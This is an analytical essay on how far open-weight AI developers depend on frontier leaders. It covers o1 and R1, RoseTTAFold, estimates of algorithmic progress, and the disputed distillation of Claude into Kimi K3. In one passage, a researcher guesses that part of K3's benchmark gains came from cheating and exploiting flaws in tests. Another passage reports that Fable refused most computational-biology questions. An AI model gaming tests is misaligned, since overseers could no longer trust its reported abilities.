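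Seeing what works can save followers a lot because developers spend so much on things that don't work. TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5* quotes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, as saying the cost of training includes exploration and failed experiments. His team says it eliminated dozens of alternatives before choosing the training method Muon.

### o1 and the models that followed

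In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced o1 and disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also published two curves showing that o1's score kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. A competitor could conclude from these curves that increasing either would probably improve its own models.

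OpenAI described some of what o1 had learned to do, such as correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. It didn't disclose the problems it trained the model on, the reward it used or the amount of computing power. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version.

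Competitors followed quickly. In November 2024, DeepSeek released a preview of R1, and Alibaba released a reasoning model called QwQ. Moonshot released a mathematics model, k0-math, the same month, then k1 in December and k1.5 in January, according to Longport. Moonshot reported that k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME, slightly above o1. DeepSeek released the full R1 on the same day as k1.5. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

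Followers still had a good deal to work out after the announcement. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible solutions, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to judge each step of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both ideas without success. R1 and k1.5 used neither, and learned mainly from whether their final answers were right.

#### Were they already on the way?

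The main ingredients of o1 were public before OpenAI announced it. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes it as an extension of "think step by step" prompting, which researchers had been exploring since a May 2022 paper. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that Anthropic's models were already writing some reasoning that users couldn't see, though OpenAI took this much further. DeepSeek also had its GRPO algorithm by then.

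DeepSeek's preview came only ten weeks after o1, which suggests that much of the groundwork was already in place. After the full release, Mark Chen, who helped lead research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer with a good base model can add this kind of training quickly once it knows what to aim for. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. The earliest public evidence of a Moonshot reasoning model is k0-math, which came two months after o1.

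It is also hard to be sure that the followers used only the demonstration. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, couldn't rule this out. But he thought other groups' attempts to replicate R1 had shown that DeepSeek's recipe probably works well enough without OpenAI's examples. If he is right, knowing that the method worked helped DeepSeek more than any text it may have collected from o1.

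#### What the tenfold saving does and doesn't measure

Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much computing power to train as R1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little. On those assumptions, the tenfold difference comes mostly from the base models, and DeepSeek had designed its own before it could learn much from o1. Anything DeepSeek saved by seeing that o1 worked would have come from experiments it didn't have to run, and neither training figure includes experiments.

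The case of GPT-3 suggests that followers' existing resources matter more than how much the leader discloses. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) examined nine similar models and found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up their development, while access to computing power was a significant barrier. Rethink Priorities, which published the study, dates the first equally good open model to May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. That model came 23 months after GPT-3, while R1 came four months after o1, even though OpenAI had disclosed far more about GPT-3 than about o1.

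The likely reason is that matching GPT-3 meant pre-training a very large model from scratch, which few organisations could afford or knew how to do. By late 2024, several developers had strong base models and needed only to add a new kind of post-training. If the next advance needs much larger base models or much more reinforcement learning, seeing it work may not help open developers follow within months.

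### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Protein research offers a cleaner test. In November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi described its jump ahead of the field as "akin to having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012", the year progress in image recognition took off.

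Minkyung Baek, a researcher at the University of Washington, watched DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2 with dread and excitement. "It felt like I just lost my job," she told Endpoints News for its article *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. She and her colleagues then set out to build a similar system. They couldn't train on AlphaFold 2's predictions in bulk, as a language model developer might train on Claude's answers, because DeepMind didn't make the system widely available until July 2021. But they could use the public databases of known protein structures.

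The group's only information about AlphaFold 2 came from DeepMind's short talk. Starkville Daily News quotes the group's leader, David Baker, as saying that they started from "several new high level concepts" that DeepMind had presented. According to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a structure, that it used attention (the mechanism at the heart of the Transformer), and that its last component accounted for how a structure can rotate in space. They didn't know the detailed architecture, what errors DeepMind had trained the system to minimise, or its other training tricks.

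*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) presented RoseTTAFold seven and a half months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2. UW Medicine said in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. Epoch AI, reading the scores off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2% on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train, so the smaller training run may explain some of the gap.

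A few hints took an academic group most of the way in well under a year. But Baker's group was already one of the best in the field, and it still fell about ten points short. The missing details could explain some of that shortfall, and DeepMind published them the same day RoseTTAFold appeared. Leading AI companies now publish much less about their language models, so open developers may have to find such details themselves.

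AlQuraishi's comparison also gives a clue to how long the field might have taken without DeepMind. Image recognition took eight years to make the progress he described. Progress on proteins might have been faster, since other groups would have tried similar networks as these became common elsewhere. But if the delay would have been even two or three years, the demonstration saved Baker's group much more time than the seven months the group took to follow.

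### How fast capabilities get cheaper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates two meanings of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computing power needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. It therefore doesn't directly measure how well followers would do alone. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability that developers can reach with a given amount of computing power.

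To estimate catch-up progress, MIRI took models from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by their scores on a general capability index. For each level of capability, it picked out the models that reached that level with less computing power than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the requirement fell. The requirement fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 per year in a weighted average across levels.

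*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that the computing power needed to train a model fell twofold a year for one capability level and about 30,000-fold a year for another, though some estimates are based on only two or three models. Commenters on the post objected that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models save on training partly by using more computing power to answer each question. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

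Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress among the most capable models instead. They used the method behind the ECI to give each model a capability *C*, and related this to the computing power *F* used to train it:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from more computing power, and *b* is how much it gains from better algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. Their estimates of *k* averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

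This estimate is very uncertain too, because it depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their computing power, rather than the most capable ones, the factor rose to about 9. They left out distilled models, and distillation probably makes catching up much faster. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between about three and four times a year.

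#### Why a high figure doesn't show independence

If the computing power needed for a capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, while a follower's own computing power grows by a factor of *g*, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's needs

lag in years = log 10 / (log *a* + log *g*)

The table applies this to the different estimates:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Lag if the follower's computing power stays the same | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
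|---|---|---|
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times (MIRI, median) | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months | 5 months |

With fourfold growth, MIRI's figures give a lag of five to seven months, close to what Epoch AI and others have measured. The falling costs in those figures already include the effect of everything followers got from the leaders, so the match doesn't show that open developers could do without them. A model that became cheap to build because its developer trained on Claude's answers counts the same as one whose developer invented a better algorithm. MIRI mentions synthetic data, distillation and knowing that something is possible as reasons why catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier.

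MIRI's estimate also depends on some model reaching a new level of capability first, because it measures how quickly others then reach the same level more cheaply. If the leaders stopped, existing capabilities might keep getting cheaper at a similar rate for a while, but we still wouldn't know how long open developers would take to reach a level nobody had reached before.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if computing power stayed the same, while frontier models have been improving by 0.55 units a year. So a little over half of the frontier's progress might continue without larger training runs, assuming research continues as before. The calculation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the leaders, or how much open developers could have produced themselves.

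### Ideas that only work at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods to test whether the newer methods help more in larger training runs. If an old method uses computing power *C* and a new one matches its results with only *C*/*f*(*C*), the new method saves a factor of *f*(*C*), which can change as *C* grows.

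Most of the methods tested gave modest efficiency gains that changed little with model size, and their combined gain was less than tenfold. The exception was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with Transformers, which helped more at larger sizes. Transformers were about 8 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating that trend to the size of notable 2023 models gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers alone.

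Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the improvement they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from this switch and a better way of dividing computing power between a model's size and its training text. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. If the pattern is right, it supports Epoch AI's view that some new algorithms favour the leaders.

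Demonstrations are more valuable to followers when a method helps only in large training runs. In a small experiment, such a method looks unremarkable and might even look worse than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computing power therefore make these methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. A leader with enough computing power can test the method at scale, and followers can learn the result without running the test themselves if the leader publishes it or releases a model that obviously depends on the method.

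Open developers aren't small by historical standards, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 300 times as much computing power to train R1 as Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer's advantage would have been obvious. Open developers can probably recognise many methods that need large training runs, unless those runs must be as large as the leaders' newest. But each full-size test might take much of their budget for a year.

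Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains people attribute to algorithms might come from better data. A leader's announcement reveals a method's results but very little about the data behind them. If data matters most, followers learn less from watching the leaders than the case of o1 suggests, and they have more reason to buy training data or collect the leaders' outputs.

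### What other industries suggest

A 1981 study by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared the costs of imitating and inventing 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Imitators could skip some research, but they still had to develop their own version, build a plant and start production.

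AI developers also have costs that they can't avoid by watching someone else, such as the final training run and the computing power for reinforcement learning. If we apply Mansfield's average to R1, DeepSeek's four months after o1 would correspond to just under six months for an original invention, so the demonstration would have saved only about two months.

This is probably too low. Mansfield and his colleagues studied products that had reached the market, so their figures don't include the ideas that companies tried and abandoned, or never dared to try. Avoiding those is much of what a follower gains from a demonstration. DeepSeek had started its research before OpenAI announced o1, so the work took longer than four months. A competitor can learn more by taking apart a drug or a machine than by studying a model whose developer hides its reasoning.

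Research by one company also helps others in its field. In a 2013 study, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used two decades of data on US companies to compare two effects of a company's research on other companies. Those working on similar technology benefit from it, but competitors can lose customers to the company that did it. The benefit was larger, and the study estimated that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it.

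In a note to its essay on followers, Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value grows by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Even if the same relationship held for a tenfold increase in others' research, the company's value would rise by only about 60% to 100%. However, market value doesn't measure technical capability, and most companies in such studies can't query a competitor's best product millions of times. The estimate supports the view that followers benefit from leaders' research, but it doesn't show how fast an open developer would advance without it.

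#### Would someone else have found it?

The strongest support for the idea that open developers would eventually reach current capability levels on their own comes from the history of science. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that important discoveries are usually made independently by more than one person, and he and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases. He thought many apparent exceptions fit the pattern too, because a scientist close to a result often drops the work on hearing that someone else has published it.

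Learning from leaders could also hide independent progress at open developers. Once OpenAI had announced o1, DeepSeek had good reason to use what it could learn from the announcement, so we can't tell what its earlier work would have led to. Chain-of-thought prompting and suitable reinforcement learning algorithms were already public, so someone else would very likely have combined them within a few years.

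Merton's cases show that discoveries tend to be made twice, but the second can come days or more than a decade after the first. Rediscovery is more likely when many people can afford the research. A mathematician needs little more than time, whereas a developer has to pay for a large training run to learn whether reinforcement learning keeps working at large scale. High costs leave fewer groups able to make a discovery, and each can afford fewer attempts.

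Other frontier leaders were also among those most likely to discover reasoning models independently. Anthropic was already experimenting with hidden reasoning, and Google had more computing power than any open developer. If OpenAI alone had stopped in August 2024, one of them might have announced something like o1 within months, and open developers would still have seen that the approach worked. If all the leaders had stopped, DeepSeek probably would have tried a large reinforcement learning run eventually, but Moonshot, which had no public record of such work before o1, might have waited for DeepSeek to go first.

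## Kimi K3 and the dispute over where its capabilities came from

People have used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to argue for all three explanations. The White House says Moonshot copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot's technical report describes several of the company's own inventions. K3 is also so large that some of its improvement must come from more computing power. All three could be true at once, so the dispute is about how much each contributed.

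### What Moonshot built

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on 27 July. According to the abstract, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them for each token. It has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through 16 of them.

In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces this in three of every four attention layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that a KDA layer instead keeps a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer looks up what the memory already holds under that token's key and writes in only the difference between that and the new information. Old information fades at different speeds in different parts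 of the memory.

Another developer has since tested KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares it with the similar method in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, using models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The models scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics with KDA.

Attention Residuals change how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and each early layer's contribution gets harder to pick out as the total grows. Attention Residuals let each of K3's 93 layers draw selectively on earlier layers' outputs. Connecting every layer to every earlier one would take too many computing resources, so Moonshot groups the layers into blocks, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

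Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so training to the same performance would take about 40% of the computing power. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, that gain is worth about 0.15 units, a little over a quarter of what frontier models gain in a year. K3 came out about a year after K2. If it improved on K2 by as much as frontier models typically do in a year, most of the improvement came from something else, such as a larger training run, better post-training or Claude's outputs.

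K3's training run was probably very large for an open developer. The model uses more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so if K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was, the run needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

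Moonshot also built on other open developers' research. genaiassembling traces K3's remaining attention layers to DeepSeek's MLA, and its method of spreading work evenly among the experts to an earlier method in DeepSeek's V3, which Moonshot improved. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that those attention layers also contain a gate from a NeurIPS conference paper. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Moonshot could therefore speed up some of its research without a leader's model.

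The report is less helpful on the disputed part, the post-training. *Kimi K3* (Diogenes / Oratis) summarises it as supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that produced nine specialist models, then on-policy distillation from those nine into a single model. The model card doesn't disclose how Moonshot collected its training data, so text from Claude could have entered during the supervised fine-tuning without appearing anywhere in the report.

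### How far behind it was

The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited K3's first place in Arena's ranking of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot itself, however, said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

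K3's results vary a great deal between tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rating from users' votes | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
| SWE Marathon, long software tasks | 42% | Fable 5: 35%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 39% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5% | Fable 5: 53.3%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 44.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% for the best |
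| ExploitBench, attacks on software | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |

The first and fourth rows come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, the second and third from Moonshot's announcement, and the last from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. On the usual Elo scale, K3's 48-point lead in front-end coding means that users would prefer its page to Fable's only about 57% of the time.

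Moonshot's choice of tests also favours K3. scaling01 counts 35 tests, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 cover vision or tool use, and none covers cyber skills or very hard mathematics.

To get a broader measure, scaling01 combined some of Moonshot's results with early results from Epoch AI and calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That puts K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier. Comparing trend lines gives a lag of 6.1 months. These figures are unofficial and based on about ten benchmarks.

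The size of the gap again depends on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 57 points on its own index, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On that index, scaling01 finds a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of the index is tool use and short coding problems, K3's strongest areas.

Neither index measures how much time or money it takes to get an answer. Moonshot ran all its tests with K3 at maximum effort. On a set of office tasks where K3 came second to Fable 5, it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis. That time and expense would be a serious handicap for a developer with few chips that used K3 for its own research.

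Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated the quality of K3's pre-training separately, based on the model's ability to do mathematics without writing out its reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt placed it about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 and, allowing for some other advantages, put K3 about eight months behind. Mowshowitz thinks K3's post-training is closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation.

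If both are right, good post-training made up for two or three of the eight months. That gain includes everything Moonshot achieved through its own reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure Claude's contribution alone. Claude's contribution could also be larger than the whole gain, since without Claude's outputs the post-training might have been further behind than the pre-training.

### The White House's accusation

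On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, posted on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions.

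Kratsios didn't publish the information he referred to. Sarah Heck, a policy executive at Anthropic, responded that Chinese theft of US models creates serious security risks, but she gave no details about K3 in the remark AsiaOne quotes. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded".

Moonshot has denied in general terms that it develops its models through distillation, but it doesn't seem to have answered this accusation specifically. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that it had not responded. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026), although his company has an interest in fewer restrictions on its chips.

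If K3 owes its strength mainly to Fable, as one accusation implies, Moonshot needs Anthropic to keep producing better models. But if the other accusation is true and the strength comes mainly from GB300 chips, Moonshot could keep using them even if Anthropic stopped. Stricter enforcement of export controls would then slow Moonshot down more than a pause at the frontier would.

### Was there time to copy Fable?

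ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？ 米高官が主張* (2026) reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale in 15 days. That count starts on 1 July, but Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, 37 days before K3. The US government then had Fable withdrawn over security concerns. AsiaOne dates the withdrawal to about a month before K3's launch, and Fable returned around 1 July. Moonshot therefore had perhaps three weeks of access over two periods.

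That is long enough to collect the text. Operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. At that rate, Moonshot could have gathered a million answers, about the size of an SFT dataset, in a day and a half.

Using the text in time would have been harder. K3's training data reportedly end in early 2026, so Fable can have contributed little or nothing to pre-training. If Moonshot had added Fable's answers at the SFT stage, it would have had only five weeks to run reinforcement learning for all nine specialists, combine them and test the result. That was a lot of work. Moonshot reports creating 51.2 million simulated computers for training and evaluation.

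Fable could more easily have helped at the end of K3's training, by grading K3's answers or supplying examples for a last round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable came too late to influence the earlier GLM-5.2. Its chance of influencing K3 was better, but probably still not good.

A pseudonymous commentator on X, quoted by NDTV, claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. If so, most of K3's capability can't have come from Fable, but the commentator gave no evidence.

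None of this rules out distillation from earlier Claude models. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of conducting millions of exchanges with Claude, so Moonshot would have had plenty of time to use the answers in K3. Kratsios could be right that Moonshot distilled Fable, even if older models contributed much more.

### Traces of Claude

K3 behaves as though Moonshot trained it on text from Claude. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes found that it claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that its reasoning tends to end, as Claude's does, with decisions about formatting. The researcher Jan Betley found that K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question was about investing in Anthropic.

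This is good evidence that K3 learned from Claude's text, either directly or through other models' data and the web. It doesn't show which Claude model the text came from, or how much the text improved K3's abilities. A model can pick up a name and a few habits from far less text than it would need to learn difficult programming.

Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. In coding sessions where the model used tools to work through a task, he found it about as good as the best public models of early 2026. His employer accuses Chinese developers of distillation, so he had little reason to understate distillation's role.

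### What the weak spots suggest

K3's cyber skills may be another clue to where its capabilities came from. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and AISI, its British counterpart, jointly tested the model on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20.

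K3 did better on a simulated attack against a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. So K3 was the strongest open-weight model on these tests, but far behind the frontier.

The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Fable refuses many cyber tasks, so a developer that trained a model on its outputs would get few good examples of them. On this theory, K3 is strong except on the kinds of tasks Claude refuses.

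Results in mathematics and computational biology don't fit the theory well. K3 is also far behind on FrontierMath, though Anthropic has no safety reason to make Claude refuse mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Fable refused most of the questions on GeneBench-Pro, which tests judgement in computational biology, yet K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5. Moonshot can't have learned much of that judgement from Fable's answers, though an earlier Claude model may have been more willing to help.

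A simpler explanation is that K3 is weaker at long, hard problems of any kind. ExploitBench and FrontierMath both contain many such problems. Moonshot may also have left cyber tasks out of K3's training, as one commenter suggested Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. So the cyber results are compatible with distillation, but they aren't much evidence for it.

### One researcher's breakdown

Gavin Leech has published the only numerical breakdown of K3's sources that has been widely discussed. It is a guess in a social media post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and it divides up K3's "outsized benchmark gains", not its capability as a whole:

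| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning for benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning for common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in tests | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real improvement that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovations that Western leaders don't already have | 10% |

Of the 15% that Leech attributes to distillation, he assigns only 3 points to imitating Claude's text, 5 to data that Moonshot's models generated and frontier models graded, and 7 to having K3 write several answers and keeping those that a frontier model judged best. If he is right, Moonshot used Claude mainly as a judge, a role for which DeepSeek used its own model when it trained R1.

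*America First* cites this estimate as evidence that US progress drives Chinese progress, but the estimate only weakly supports that claim. If we exclude benchmark tuning and cheating, which raise scores without making a model much more useful, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 55 points, or 27%. The estimate also doesn't cover the much larger part of K3's ability that Leech wasn't trying to explain.

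Leech's 10% for innovation doesn't measure Moonshot's own research either. He excludes KDA and several other methods because he thinks the Western leaders already have something equivalent. But if Moonshot or another open developer invented a method without seeing the leaders' version, it could have done so without the leaders. Leech also excludes a system that saves computing power because in his view it doesn't add capability. One reader objected that such savings let a developer train a larger model, and Mowshowitz agreed.

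### Why staying on the trend proves little

K3's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, as Mowshowitz points out. If access to Fable had given Moonshot a sudden large advantage, we would expect K3 to be above the line. But a boost of a month or two would be too small to detect. In scaling01's data, Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year, and the top of K3's confidence interval is 2.7 points above the central estimate, which is more than two months of progress.

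K3 also has nearly twice as many parameters as V4 Pro, the next-largest recent Chinese model, and a more efficient design. These advantages should have raised its score, but it was only on trend. Perhaps Chinese developers have needed a step this large every so often to stay on trend. Mowshowitz expects that Moonshot won't be able to repeat it for a while. If he is right, its next model may have to improve in some other way.

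Above all, the trend line already includes distillation. scaling01 finds that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since some time between August and October 2025. Distillation is one possible reason, along with tuning for well-known tests and the general ease of catching up. The points would fall on a straight line whether Claude's outputs contributed about equally to each model or not at all.

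Fable's withdrawal in June doesn't help separate these cases. It lasted only a few weeks, came when K3 was nearly finished, and left Moonshot with whatever it had already collected from older Claude models.

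## Whether a slower frontier lowers the level open models reach or delays it

Kimi K3 fell on the trend line for Chinese models, but that line already includes whatever the leaders contributed. The same problem affects every estimate of the lag. A small mathematical model shows why, and what would have to happen for anyone to tell how much open models depend on the leaders. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its two most important numbers and real progress comes in jumps.

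### A model of leaders and followers

Let *F* be the ECI score of the best leader's model and *O* the score of the best open-weight model. The frontier rises by *g* points a year. Open models gain

*a* + *b*(*F* − *O*) points a year while they are behind, and *a* points a year once they are level or ahead.

The independent rate, *a*, is how fast open models would improve with no leader ahead of them. The catch-up rate, *b*, is how strongly a visible lead speeds them up. If *b* is 2, each point of the lead adds two points a year to their pace. This effect ends when open models catch up, because they have nothing left to copy. As Epoch AI argues, only a follower's own inventions can take it past the leader.

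If open models fall far behind, the pull gets stronger and they gain ground. If they come close, it weakens and the leaders draw away again. The gap settles at the size where both sides advance equally fast:

steady gap = (*g* − *a*) / *b*

Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024. A lag of four months, its usual estimate, is then a gap of 5 points. Very different combinations of *a* and *b* produce exactly that gap:

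| Setting | *a* | *b* | Points a year open models gain alone | Points a year they gain from the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| High dependence | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total dependence | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

In all three settings, open models gain 15 points a year and stay four months behind as long as the leaders keep advancing. We therefore can't tell from a steady lag whether open developers depend on the leaders for a third of their progress or all of it.

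### If the leaders stopped or slowed down

Suppose every leader stops today, with open models *G* points behind. Open models then draw level after

years = ln(1 + *bG*/*a*) / *b*

On this estimate, open models reach the level where the leaders stopped after about 5 months with low dependence and 7 months with high dependence. With total dependence, they come within a point of that level after about 6 months but never reach it, because the pull of the frontier fades as the gap closes. If the leaders hadn't stopped, open models would have reached the same level after 4 months. A halt therefore does little to keep today's best capabilities out of open models.

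A slower frontier matters much more for capabilities that nobody has yet. The table shows where open models would stand relative to today's frontier after two years, and what would have happened if the leaders had stopped two years ago.

| | Low dependence | High dependence | Total dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders carry on: open models in two years | 25 points above | 25 points above | 25 points above |
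| Leaders halt today: open models in two years | 16 points above | 7 points above | level |
| Leaders halve their pace: open models in two years | 17 points above | 14 points above | 12 points above |
| Leaders halve their pace: eventual lag | none, open models overtake after 13 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Leaders halted two years ago: open models reach their present level | 0.9 years late | 3.5 years late | never |

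A halt lowers the level that open models reach by any given date, whichever setting is right, and delays every higher level. Both describe the same effect, the first in points and the second in time. The distinction matters only if the independent rate is zero, because open models then never reach some levels.

The delay also grows with the capability level. Each point beyond the level where the leaders stopped adds about 0.4 months with low dependence and 1.6 months with high dependence. A capability just past today's frontier would arrive slightly late, but one 50 points past it would arrive almost two years late with low dependence and about seven years late with high dependence.

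The ratchet objection holds to some extent in all three settings. Two more years of racing would leave open models 9, 18 or 25 points higher than a halt would. Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So even if open developers make two-thirds of their progress alone, the leaders' next two years would raise open models by more than that gap.

Halving the leaders' pace lowers the level open models reach after two years by 8 to 13 points, a narrower range than the 9 to 25 points for a halt. Followers that depend on the leaders don't stall, because the leaders are still advancing. If open models depend entirely on the leaders, the lead in months stays exactly the same, because both sides slow down equally. The leaders' fear of losing their lead by slowing down is justified only if followers can make a good deal of progress alone.

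#### How long a halt would have to last

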